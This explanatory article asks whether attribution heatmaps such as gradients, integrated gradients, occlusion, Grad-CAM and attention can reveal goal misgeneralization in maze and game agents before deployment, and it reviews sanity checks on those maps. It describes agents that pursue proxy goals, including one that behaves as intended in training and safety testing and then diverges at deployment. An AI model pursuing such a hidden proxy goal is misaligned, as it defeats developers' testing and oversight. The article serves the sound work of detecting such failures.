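# Can spatial attribution reliably expose goal misgeneralization before an agent is deployed?

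## What would it take to expose a wrong goal before deployment?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its developers trained it to pursue. Many of the clearest cases come from small game-playing agents. For example, a simulated mouse that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in one corner still runs to that corner when the cheese is moved. Spatial attribution methods score each region of an input image by how much it contributes to, or influences, a neural network's output. They usually display the scores as a heatmap over the image, called an attribution map or saliency map.

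A spatial attribution map might let developers check an agent's goal before deployment. If the map highlighted the corner but not the cheese, they could spot the mouse's wrong goal and retrain it. Whether this can work reliably depends on what kind of thing an agent's goal is, and therefore on how training produces it.

### How an agent learns its way through a maze

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the field, contrasts this with supervised learning, where a system studies examples already labeled with the right answer. A reinforcement learner has no such labels and has to find out for itself which actions lead to reward.

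Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used mazes simple enough to do the sums by hand. The agent sees a picture of a grid, eight squares by eight, and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal object earns +1 and ends the attempt; every other move costs 0.1. An agent that arrives on its fifth move therefore pays four penalties and collects the prize, for a total of 0.6, while one that wanders and arrives on its ninth gets 0.2. This total is the return, and training aims to make it as large as possible. (Many set-ups also shrink rewards that come later; the sums here ignore that.)

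The agent's policy, also called the actor, chooses actions by taking in the picture and giving each of the four moves a probability. Its value function, also called the critic, estimates future reward. *A Practical Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the expected return from a given situation if the agent follows its current policy from there on. On a square five moves from the goal, under a policy that always takes the shortest route, the value is 0.6. If the agent first steps the wrong way, it needs seven moves in all and will end up with 0.4, so that step was 0.2 worse than the policy's usual choice. Over millions of moves, training makes such steps rarer and better-than-expected ones more common.

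Training uses an external reward to adjust the agent's network weights until they earn high returns in the training mazes, but nobody writes a goal into the agent. If the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, a policy that heads for the cheese and one that heads for the corner make the same moves and earn the same return, so the reward cannot steer training toward one over the other.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong thing

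In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They define goal misgeneralization as an agent earning little reward in changed conditions because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. The intended goal is what the developers meant the training reward to teach, in this case reaching the cheese. The proxy goal is a goal that correlated with the intended one in training and that the agent may pursue instead, in this case reaching the corner.

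In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck, dies, or moves about at random. This is easy to distinguish from goal misgeneralization by eye in a maze but harder elsewhere, so Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal test. It compares how probable a path is if the agent was heading for a target, averaged over possible targets, with how probable it is if the agent was following a fixed table of reactions, averaged over possible tables. If the reward is low and the path is more probable under the first explanation, the test classifies the failure as goal misgeneralization. The test worked on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that something goal-directed had produced routes leading straight to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for paths that wandered until they hit a memorized route. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation soon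 becomes intractable in larger environments, so researchers must judge competence mostly by watching the agent.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) widened the definition to any learning system and added the requirement that the model still be capable of the intended goal in the new conditions, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do the task. In the paper's running example, an agent has to visit colored spheres in the right order and trains alongside a bot that knows the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the bot with one that always took a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it around the obstacles and accumulated penalties, scoring far below random movement.

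Shah and colleagues treat a goal as a pattern in behavior, and do not require the agent to represent it internally or to "desire" anything. Spatial attribution highlights regions of an image, and a goal in this sense need not correspond to any of them.

A badly specified reward is a different problem from a misgeneralized goal. Sutton and Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a chess program that earns reward for taking pieces and might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. That program does well by a reward that is wrong. An agent with a misgeneralized goal does badly by the reward once conditions change, and the reward may be flawless, so rereading the reward code will not reveal the fault. Ordinary testing will not reveal it either if the tests resemble the training. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents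 Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a misgeneralized goal as one that produces the intended behavior in training and safety testing, then diverges at deployment.

### When a proxy can take over

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be diverse enough to teach robust skills; otherwise the agent memorizes sequences of moves and fails when something changes. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training and diverges from it later. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, but whether an agent adopts the proxy also depends largely on what its network and training algorithm make easy to learn. For example, a corner may be simpler to detect than cheese.

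Adding a few training levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal, such as mazes with the cheese elsewhere, sometimes fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement in one of their games when 2% of the levels were of this kind. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why this fix is unreliable. In the paper's terms, a level is distinguishing if a policy that is perfect for the proxy can do badly there by the intended goal. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, a policy that chases the proxy on those levels and does as well as possible everywhere else loses at most α in average return. Real training stops short of the optimum by a small margin ε. If α is no larger than ε, the proxy-chasing policy counts as good enough, and training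 may settle on it.

In experiments with ordinary training, agents kept the wrong goal until around 10% of training levels distinguished it from the intended one in two environments, and until around 1% did in a third. Training that seeks out the levels where the agent falls furthest short usually lowered those thresholds. So including some mazes with the cheese away from the corner does not rule out that the agent has learned to go to the corner.

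### What agents share with image classifiers

Image classifiers have an older and better-studied version of this problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe classifiers that recognize cows on grass but fail on cows at the beach. Grass is a spurious cue, an input feature that predicts the right answer in the training data without being a reason for it. A shortcut is a model's learned reliance on a spurious cue. Shortcuts resemble proxy goals so closely that Shah and colleagues count some as misgeneralized goals, including a classifier's use of snow in the picture to tell wolves from huskies. In both the maze and the photographs, two cues coincided during training and the model learned the wrong one.

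An agent's proxy, though, can be a place, as it was for the mouse, or a direction or an intermediate step. Another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, in the platform game CoinRun, learned to run right and went past the coin. In a game where keys open chests and only chests earn reward, an agent learned to gather keys. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way for keys it had no use for. It is hard to say what an attribution map should highlight in these cases, because a direction has no pixels of its own and a sound agent also has to look at keys. The proxy was a visible feature of an object only in one maze variant, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time.

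Classifiers can also learn shortcuts that aren't tied to an object. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons on images where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer matched. A heatmap for that network would plausibly highlight the star, as would one for a network that had learned the shape.

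Evidence from image classifiers is relevant to agents because the networks and mapping methods overlap. Langosco and colleagues' agents process pixels through a convolutional network, a type also used to classify photographs, and the researchers made their maps with a method first published for image classifiers. Classifiers are also easier to study in bulk, since an experimenter can plant a cue in the training data and so know what the model relies on. Failures on classifiers are stronger evidence than successes, because maps that miss a visible cue in a single still picture are unlikely to do better on an agent whose proxy is a direction, while maps that reveal the cue may still fail on that agent.

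A wrong goal in an agent is harder to expose than a shortcut in a classifier because a classifier gives one answer per image, while an agent's goal shows only over a series of choices, each of which changes what it sees next. When the cheese and the corner lie in the same direction, a single frame and move fit both goals equally well. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, goal misgeneralization differs because the shortcut is in the reward function the agent appears to follow, not merely in how it produces outputs. Langosco and colleagues add that capability and goal are hard to separate in supervised learning. A classifier that misses a cow on a beach may have failed to recognize cows, or may be competently recognizing grass instead, and it produces no sequence of actions, such as a route through a maze, that could show which.

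### What "reliably expose" should mean

One striking heatmap of one faulty agent proves little. A check that reliably exposes wrong goals before deployment would have to meet five criteria.

1. It catches most defective models. Measuring this takes a collection of models whose faults the experimenters know by some other means, which is why planted cues and deliberately rigged mazes carry so much of the evidence.

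2. It seldom accuses sound ones. Imagine a hundred agents, ten of them with a proxy goal, and a check that catches nine of the ten but also flags a fifth of the sound ones. That makes 18 false alarms, and two accusations in three are wrong. The danger is real in mazes, where a perfectly sound agent has to attend to walls and corners to find its way.

3. It works when nobody has named the cue. Once a developer suspects the corner, moving the cheese and watching the mouse answers the question without any map. Shah and colleagues call it a core difficulty to anticipate, before deployment, all the kinds of variety that will matter. Attribution would be most useful for the cues that nobody thought to vary.

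4. It works on data available before deployment. Geirhos and colleagues point out that no score on test images drawn from the same source as the training images can separate the intended rule from a shortcut that fits them equally well. Attribution might still do so in principle, because it examines how a network arrives at its output, and two policies that act alike on every training level may arrive there differently. A map that gives the fault away only on a picture with the cheese already moved falls short of this.

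5. It supports a correct prediction of behavior in new conditions. There is something regular to predict. Brown and Young tested 108 maze agents on 276 pairings of objects, most of them new to the agents, and a simple ranking of the objects for each agent correctly gave the preferred one in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. Rules of thumb will not do the predicting, however. Shape guided Brown and Young's agents more than color did, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines went by color. Someone who concludes from a map that an agent follows shape should be able to name the object it will walk to when shape and color conflict, and be right.

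## What does each kind of attribution map measure?

A heatmap that highlights the corner of the mouse's maze is evidence about the mouse's goal only if the auditor knows what the colors measure. A network condenses thousands of pixel values into one output, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many ways of dividing the credit among the pixels are consistent with that output. Each method adds assumptions to pick one, so different methods measure different things. In the formulas below, f is the output under examination, such as a classifier's score for "cow" or an agent's value estimate, and xᵢ is the value of pixel i.

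### Slopes at a single point

The plain gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each pixel:

∂f/∂xᵢ

A gradient saliency map measures how fast the network's output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter and everything else stayed the same. Software computes this rate of change, or slope, for all pixels at once by running the network forward and then passing derivatives back through its layers. A color pixel has three slopes, for red, green and blue, and researchers commonly plot the largest in absolute value.

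Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the pixel's own value:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels, the product of pixel i's value and its gradient is exactly what that pixel adds to the total. In a deep network, the product is only an approximation, and it is zero for any pixel whose value is zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that if black is coded as 0, the map for a classifier that correctly recognizes a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

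Both methods can also mislead where the output has leveled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function equal to min(1, x), which rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. Suppose x is the strength of the visual evidence for a coin, and the output is an agent's estimate that reward is near. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Slightly more or less evidence would not change the output at this point, but the agent is not ignoring the coin, since removing it would lower the output from 1 to 0.

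### Slopes along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids this problem by comparing the image with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of a signal, often an all-black picture. It averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the image and multiplies by the distance traveled:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For min(1, x) with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 1/2, so multiplying by the change in x gives an attribution of 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output from 0 to 1. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is called completeness.

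Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the true value, and they advise checking that the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. In the example, ten steps give only 0.8 if the software counts the slope at the bend as 0, and this check would reveal the error.

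Completeness does not show how cues combine. Suppose an agent's value estimate, f, depends on a coin, x₁, and the wall at the end of the level, x₂, and both are present (x₁ = x₂ = 1). f could be min(1, x₁ + x₂) if either cue is enough for a high estimate, or x₁ × x₂ if the agent needs both. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes 1/2 to the coin and 1/2 to the wall in both cases. But when the coin is away from the wall, the first agent would value the bare wall at 1 and the second would value it at 0.

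### Taking something out of the picture

Occlusion can tell these two agents apart. It covers a patch p of the image with a reference value, such as gray, and measures the fall in the output:

f(x) − f(x with patch p replaced)

If the agent needs both cues, the coin and the wall, covering either one lowers the output by 1. If either cue is enough, covering just one has no effect, so an occlusion map that covers one patch at a time would be blank. The auditor would have to cover both together to see that they matter.

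The weak point is the replacement. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, object that a gray square brings in colors and edges of its own and might, for example, make a classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. A fall in the output can also come from the strangeness of the altered image rather than from the loss of the patch. Greydanus and colleagues therefore blur a small area instead. If I is the game frame, A a blurred copy and M a soft spot centered on the chosen location, the altered frame is

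I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

In the game Pong, blurring the ball makes its position uncertain without adding a new object. The score for a location is half the squared change in the agent's outputs when that location is blurred. Blurring doesn't change an area of uniform color, so the interior of a large plain wall would score close to zero even if the agent relied on it.

### Methods that clean up the picture

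Maps of the plain gradient are usually speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that much of the speckle is meaningless, because the slopes can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to n copies of the image and averages the resulting maps:

(1/n) × Σ map(x + noise)

*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* (2017) recommends averaging the maps from about 50 copies of an image, each with added noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range. These settings were chosen by eye, since there was no ground truth to compare the maps with. The paper also says that the scattered pixels in an unsmoothed map might be central to the network's decision. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses similar settings and still calls it uncertain whether the noise in the maps reflects the model or the method. If a shortcut depended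 on a few scattered pixels, averaging could hide it from an auditor.

SmoothGrad does not reliably fix flat spots either. For min(1, x) at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 1 puts about 16% of the samples on the sloping part of the curve, so the averaged gradient is about 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.4, a fifth of the range from 0 to 2, it is about 0.006. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. The developer will deploy the unsmoothed model, whose gradient at x = 2 is zero in this example.

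*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which produces crisp pictures by changing the backward pass. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into 0. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at every unit that output 0 in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever it is negative. The method cannot identify negative influence on the output, which Wang and colleagues call a clear drawback.

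It is hard to say what guided backpropagation measures. The function min(1, x) can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x) or as x − ReLU(x − 1), which agree for every x. At x = 2, guided backpropagation gives 0 for the first version and 1 for the second, so two networks that behave identically can get different maps. Guided backpropagation also fails the randomization tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass.

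### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on a layer inside the network. A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some pattern appears. Write Aᵏ for the kth grid. Grad-CAM averages the slope of f over all the cells of that grid to get a weight αₖ, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

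map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Grad-CAM measures where the patterns that raise the output appear in the image. Its map has the same resolution as the convolutional layer it comes from, which is 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image.

Averaging the slopes can hide a feature whose position determines which way an agent moves. Suppose one feature map detects coins. A coin to the right of the agent raises the score for "move right", with a slope of +2 in each cell on that side, and a coin to the left lowers it, with a slope of −2. The average is 0, so the coin is missing from the attribution map even though it determines the move. Classifiers that average each feature map over the whole image before a linear final layer don't have this problem, because their slopes are the same in every cell. Sarpong and Commey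 describe a variant, HiResCAM, that multiplies each cell by its own slope instead of the average.

The table gives the cost of one map and, where the method applies, its result for min(1, x) at x = 2.

| Method | Cost of one map | Result at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | One forward and one backward pass | 0 |
| Gradient times input | One forward and one backward pass | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 20 to 300 gradient computations | 1 |
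| SmoothGrad, noise of 1 | About 50 gradient computations | 0.16 |
| Guided backpropagation | One forward and one backward pass | 0 or 1, depending on the wiring |
| Grad-CAM | One forward and a partial backward pass | Needs a convolutional layer |
| Occlusion, replacement value 0 | One forward pass per patch, plus one | 1 |
| Blur perturbation | 257 forward passes for an 80-by-80 frame, scored at every fifth pixel | Needs an image |
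| Attention weights | One forward pass | Needs attention layers |

Cost adds up for agents, because an auditor has to look at many frames. Blur maps for a thousand frames take 257,000 forward passes.

### Choices that change the picture

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An auditor has to choose several settings for these methods, and in their view such a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share the same settings; otherwise, the settings alone may explain it.

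An integrated gradients map compares the image with a baseline, so changing the baseline can change the attributions. For min(1, x) at x = 2, integrated gradients gives 1 from a baseline of 0 but 0 from a baseline of 1, because the output is the same at 1 and at 2. For x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the attributions from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image for object recognition.

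A maze has no obvious equivalent. An all-black frame is unlike anything the mouse met in training, so the network's outputs along much of the path may be arbitrary. The same maze without the cheese looks more natural, but the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for every pixel that the two pictures share, so only pixels where the cheese was can get a nonzero score. That map could show that the cheese makes no difference to the mouse, but it could not show that the corner matters.

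The sign of an attribution matters because a coin should raise an agent's value estimate and a hazard should lower it. A map of absolute values highlights both in the same color, and Grad-CAM leaves out whatever lowers the output. Signed maps can also mislead, because, as Smilkov and colleagues observe, the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one, though both are evidence for a ball. They found absolute values clearer for photographs and signed values more useful for handwritten digits, which are always white. Adebayo and colleagues found that choosing between signed and absolute values can change whether two maps count as similar. A few extreme pixels can also leave the rest of a map almost black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile.

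Attribution maps computed at later layers show less spatial detail but reflect more meaningful features. Selvaraju and colleagues prefer the last convolutional layer, where units respond to things like parts of objects, and report that Grad-CAM is much worse at telling classes apart at earlier layers. Integrated gradients can also be applied to a hidden layer instead of the pixels, as researchers did with a CoinRun agent.

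An agent has several outputs that an attribution map could explain, whereas a classifier has one obvious choice, the score of the class it chose. A map of the value function shows what the agent's estimate of future reward depends on, and a map of the policy shows what its next move depends on. Greydanus and colleagues found that the two generally highlight very different regions. In the game Breakout, their trained agent's policy map centered on the ball and paddle, while its value map highlighted the upper left corner of the brick wall, where the agent could tunnel through.

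Policy maps also require a choice between explaining all the actions together, one action, or the difference between two. The policy score of Greydanus and colleagues combines the changes in all the action scores, measured before the network converts them to probabilities. For example, an agent might score "right" at 1.0 and "jump" at 0.9. If blurring one spot raises both scores by 2, the probabilities stay the same, but the spot gets an importance of 4. If blurring another spot swaps the two scores, the agent's preferred move changes, but the spot gets an importance of only 0.01.

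A map for a single action avoids some of this. For agents that estimate the value of each action, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) describes an occlusion map that measures how far that value falls when a patch is covered. But a feature can raise an action's score without being the reason the agent preferred that action. Suppose a coin adds 3 to the scores for both "right" and "jump", and a gap in the floor adds 1 to "jump" alone. A map for "jump" will mostly highlight the coin, while a map for "jump" minus "right" will highlight only the gap, which is the reason for jumping. An auditor who wants to know why a mouse went to the corner instead of the cheese needs a map of the difference between the two moves' scores, on a frame where the corner and the cheese require different moves.

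*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) builds a contrast of this kind into a method called VisionMask, which trains a second network to draw one map per action. The agent should still choose its original action when background color replaces everything outside the region marked for that action, and should have no preference among actions when it sees only the rest of the frame. On Super Mario Bros, VisionMask reproduced the agent's choices with 95.9% accuracy, against 16.9% for the blur maps. The gap was much smaller in a driving simulation, at 98.1% against 92.7%. Part of VisionMask's advantage comes from training for something very close to this test. Blur maps measure whether the agent's outputs change when a small region loses detail, not whether the highlighted regions are enough by themselves.

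### Attention weights and the dispute over them

Some networks come with numbers that look like a ready-made attribution map. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. In an attention layer, every token produces a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each query with all the keys, turns the matches into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to mix the values:

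output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) × V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a query, and softmax produces the weights. Plotting the weights over the patches gives an attention map with almost no extra computation.

Attention weights describe how information is mixed inside the network, which is different from how much a patch influences the output. Suppose a layer gives the corner of a maze a weight of 0.9 and the cheese a weight of 0.1, and that the value is 0 for the corner and 5 for the cheese. The output is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and all of it comes from the cheese, which received a tenth of the attention. From the second layer on, each token also contains information from other patches, so a high weight on the corner's token may pass on information about the cheese. Similarly, Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that in networks that combine attention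 with a memory, the input can reach the output by other routes, so attention alone gives an incomplete picture.

Jain and Wallace argued that attention is not explanation. As Sarpong and Commey summarize the critique, different attention patterns can produce identical or nearly identical predictions, so the output does not identify one pattern as the reason for it. For example, if the corner and the cheese had the same value, the layer would produce the same result whether the weights were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9, but the two attention maps would suggest opposite goals.

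Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can be one plausible explanation without being the only one. They proposed testing whether the trained network would plausibly produce a given attention pattern. By that standard, a pattern that an experimenter sets by hand is weaker evidence if the network would never produce it.

The two sides differ mainly over what an explanation has to do. Someone who wants a possible account of a prediction may accept one of several, but an auditor who has to predict where the mouse will go once the cheese has moved must rule out the accounts that predict a different destination. Jain and Wallace's objection is hard to answer for that purpose. Even with a plausible pattern, the auditor would still need to run an intervention test by changing the scene and watching the output.

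Later work on transformers has mostly tried to replace raw attention with a more complete measure. Attention rollout tracks how information mixes between tokens across the whole network. It averages each layer's attention weight matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the information a token keeps, and multiplies the results. It still ignores the values, so it would favor the corner in the example above. It also doesn't depend on which output is being explained, so an agent's rollout map for "left" is the same as its map for "right". Relevance propagation for transformers starts from the output score and passes it back through the attention layers and the layers between them, keeping the total relevance constant.

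Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, agree with the critics that attention maps offer only partial and insufficient cues, and they changed the network itself. In a standard vision transformer, a classification token collects information from patches that have already mixed. In their Hindered Transformer, the patches never mix, and the classification token only adds up what it draws from them. The final score is then an exact sum of the patches' contributions, but the network loses some accuracy. On six image datasets, its maps did better than those of earlier interpretable transformers and of methods applied after training, in tests that add or remove image regions in order of importance.

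This is of limited help for auditing an existing agent, because the developer would have to build and train the agent on the new design from the start. The exact sum also can't be used to predict what happens when a patch is removed, because the attention weights must still add up to 1. Removing the cheese would raise the weights on the remaining patches and change their contributions.

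## Do attribution maps depend on what the model has learned?

A mouse that has learned to reach the cheese and one that has learned to reach the corner may run the same network architecture on the same picture of a maze, and differ only in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An attribution method that gives the same map whatever the weights are cannot help an auditor tell these mice apart, however convincing the map looks. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two randomization tests of whether maps depend on what a model has learned, and other researchers have since used, criticized and revised them.

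### Erasing what the network learned

In the model parameter randomization test, the experimenter computes an attribution map for an image using a trained network, replaces some of the trained weights with random numbers, computes the map again and measures how similar the two maps are. In the cascading version, the experimenter randomizes the output layer first and works back toward the input until no trained weights remain. In the independent version, the experimenter randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the rest intact, to find out which layers the map depends on. Adebayo and colleagues ran these tests on Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and on small networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

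The data randomization test instead breaks the relationship between images and labels by shuffling the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 may be labeled 7. The experimenter trains a new network until it matches the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. The network can do this only by memorizing them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The experimenter then compares the new network's attribution maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A survey of brain-imaging research, *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), calls this test extremely time-consuming, because training on random labels is slow and needs its own settings. Most later studies have run only the weight test.

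Both tests need a measure of how alike two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues used four:

- Spearman rank correlation with signs puts the pixels in order from the most negative score to the most positive and compares the orders.
- Spearman rank correlation of absolute values orders the pixels by the strength of their scores, whatever the sign.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches.
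- The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) records the directions of the edges in each part of a map, and the experimenter correlates the records of the two maps.

Identical maps score 1 on all four measures. To check what a low score looks like, the researchers compared random noise with the gradient maps of 50 photographs, and the average score was within 0.002 of zero on each.

### Which maps changed

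The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed as the weights did. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to sharpen it. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues used a network trained to estimate a child's age from a skeletal X-ray. Guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and a copy with completely random weights, so a radiologist could have learned nothing from the map about how the trained network estimates age.

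The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input were mixed. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages of randomization. These maps also resembled the originals as measured by SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Shuffling the labels had similar effects. The maps from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network had only memorized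 random labels.

### Why the outline survives

The outlines remain when the weights change because these methods multiply by the input. Consider the linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and an image with one bright and one dark pixel, x = (10, 0.1). With weights (1, 1), gradient times input gives scores of (10, 0.1). With weights (−0.5, 2), the scores are (−5, 0.2). The second model responds negatively to the bright pixel and four times as strongly to the dark one, yet the bright pixel's score is still far larger in absolute value. If the signs are kept, the dark pixel ranks higher, because 0.2 is greater than −5. The plain gradient equals the weights, so it changes from (1, 1) to (−0.5, 2).

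The dark pixel gets the larger absolute score only if w₂ is more than 100 times as large as w₁ in magnitude. If both weights come from the same normal distribution centered on zero, this happens about 0.6% of the time. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same scores as gradient times input in a linear model, so it has the same problem.

Adebayo and colleagues found that the effect was particularly strong for images of handwritten digits, whose background is coded as zero. Many Atari games also show small figures on a nearly black background. A map multiplied by the input would therefore tend to highlight the figures regardless of what the agent had learned about them.

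Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from multiplying by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. They ran the cascading test on an Inception network, using integrated gradients with and without this factor. Without it, the SSIM between the original and randomized maps fell by almost half, and the maps looked random from the third layer on. They recommend comparing the maps with and without the factor. On a text classifier, both versions were sensitive to the weights. Each word in that classifier is represented by a long list of numbers, and the software adds up the scores over the list, so positive and negative scores tend to cancel out.

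Whether integrated gradients passes the cascading test also depends on the similarity measure. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber et al., 2022) cites a reply by Sundararajan and Taly showing that the method passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. This is little help to an auditor who looks at a heatmap of absolute values, because it leaves out the signs, which are the part that changed.

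### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image, using neither a trained model nor training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with attribution maps of the same photographs and found some of them strikingly similar. The closest matches were maps from guided backpropagation and its variants, which had also changed least in the randomization tests. Edges often coincide with the object that a classifier is naming, so someone who expects the map to highlight that object will think it has.

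Convolution can produce edges in a map without any training. Take a row of six pixels with values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, and a small network that sums the outputs of units that each compute ReLU(2 × one pixel − the next pixel). On the flat stretches the units are on, because 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 and 2 × 5 − 5 = 5. At the jump, 2 × 1 − 5 = −3, so that unit is off. The gradient of the network's output with respect to a pixel is 2 − 1 = 1 in a flat stretch away from the ends of the row, −1 at the last pixel before the jump, and 2 at the first pixel after it. The gradient map therefore marks the edge, although the weights 2 and −1 are arbitrary.

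Adebayo and colleagues derived the same result for a three-by-three-pixel filter. The pattern of active units around a pixel determines its slope, and pixels in a uniform area share a pattern, so they have the same slope. In a maze, the walls, the corner, the mouse and the cheese all have edges, so a map that outlines them is weak evidence that the mouse relies on any of them.

### How the task affects the result

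*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that the choice of images can decide the outcome of a sanity check. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a correct map of a trained classifier should highlight it. An untrained network also responds to shapes, so its map may highlight the digit too. The maps would then look alike even if the method does depend on the weights. A milder form of the problem may affect ImageNet photographs, which the paper says usually show a single centered object.

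They therefore average the comparison over several tasks for which the image could serve:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

Here S(x; M) is the attribution map of image x for model M, Mₜ is a model trained on task t, M′ is an untrained model, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. If Λ is zero, the map does not depend on whether the model is trained.

One of their tasks was to say whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks on this task, even when the digit was complete. In another experiment, some pictures contained a rectangle or a circle as well as a digit. One network learned to name the digit and another learned to say which shape, if any, was present, each with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the digit for the first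 network and the shape for the second.

They also paired small photographs from two groups of ImageNet classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group. It reached about 77% accuracy. Maps of this network highlighted only the relevant photograph, while maps of an untrained network highlighted both.

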